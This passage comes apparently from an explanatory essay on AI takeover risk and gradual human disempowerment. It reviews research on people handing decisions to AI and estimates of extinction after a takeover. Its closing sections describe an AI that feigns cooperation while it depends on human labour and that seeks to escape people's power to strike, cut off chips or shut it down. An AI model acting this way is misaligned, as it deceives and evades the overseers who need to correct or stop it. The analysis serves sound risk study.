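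The author describes these as rough guesses on a very speculative topic. Much of the estimated risk of extinction, 15 percentage points, comes from industrial growth after the takeover, when AI systems might build so much that the Earth became uninhabitable. Growth on that scale would require an industry that no longer depended on people. Until then, the author notes, an AI might spare people partly to keep human allies during a transition.

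### Losing control while still being needed

AI systems could also gain power without seizing it, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call gradual disempowerment. They argue that people influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. People also have influence because institutions cannot function without their participation, and so must take some account of what people want. AI can weaken both kinds of influence as it replaces human work and thought.

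The second kind of control could fade if, for example, a government came to rely less on taxing wages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these taxes bring in 60% of its revenue. A long general strike would be ruinous, so the government has to listen to workers. If taxes from AI companies grew until wages supplied only 5%, the same strike would hardly affect the budget. People could still vote, but they would have lost another source of influence without any change in the law.

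People can lose control of decisions to an AI that still depends on their labour. For example, a power company might first use AI to suggest which lines to repair. Managers check each suggestion, find that they rarely change one, and stop checking. Later the company also lets the system set budgets and hire contractors, because this saves money. The AI still could not run without the technicians who climb the poles, but it now makes the decisions, and they rely on it for their instructions and pay.

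*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence about how readily people hand over decisions to AI. The study used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, lead them to leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make choices that should reflect their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But if each of the 800 million people who use ChatGPT in a week had just one conversation, a similar rate could mean several hundred thousand such cases.

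In one group of conversations, people asked Claude for the exact wording of their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and apparently used it with little or no change. Other users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and the phrase "it wasn't me" came up.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were sending feedback. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers use people's ratings to train models, so training could reward the behaviour. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm, and letting a chatbot write a love letter does not mean giving up any control over society.

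Sharma and colleagues suggest that important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. Before people have to compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. The drift could happen if those teams do better than people alone and the AI strongly influences what the teams value and decide.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe feedback in which each loss of control leads to the next, but leave out the opposing feedback from people's resistance. People interpret what is happening to them and respond. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off conflicts and political movements long before such AI existed.

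Local opposition has already blocked or delayed American data centres, which supports Jedlička's view that people will not simply watch. It is less clear that they would resist in time. Jedlička also lists attachment to AI and lock-in among the forces that shape what happens. Lock-in is the difficulty of changing course once society has invested in it, and both forces could make people defend the systems they rely on. Workers could use AI's dependence on them as leverage, but a strike needs many of them to act together, while each can earn a wage by continuing to work.

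Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to take decisions back. The power company in the example could preserve a way to do so by keeping managers who can still plan the repairs. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's.

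### A reason to cooperate, or to automate

An AI that needs people has a reason to treat them well enough that they keep working and do not shut it down. It might pay them, keep its agreements and help prevent wars or epidemics that would interrupt its supplies. This cooperation could last a long time if trading with people stayed cheaper than replacing them.

Dependence on people also gives an AI a reason to replace them. Workers can strike, governments can cut off chips, and a company can withdraw a model. Robots that an AI controlled would do none of these things. The more often people used their power to stop AI systems, the more an AI with long-term goals would gain by escaping it. The power is still useful, since people who never used it would have no control at all, but this incentive makes it important to watch who controls the robots.

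An AI's good behaviour while it depends on people is therefore weak evidence about its goals. An AI that valued human lives and one that was only waiting for better robots could act identically. Companies may also automate the work AI systems need people for, even if no AI seeks this.

After that point, people's safety would depend on whether AI systems had some other reason to spare them. Redwood Research argues that even a slight concern for people might be enough to stop industrial growth from causing human extinction, because keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month. The author estimates a roughly 70% chance that AI systems would have such a concern and that it would be enough. A reader who finds the reasoning sensible gives no more than a 10 to 15% chance that AI systems would care about people even a little, and nobody has a good way to choose between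 these estimates.

As long as AI is not self-sufficient, its need for human labour makes it much less likely that an AI acting on its own will drive humanity extinct.
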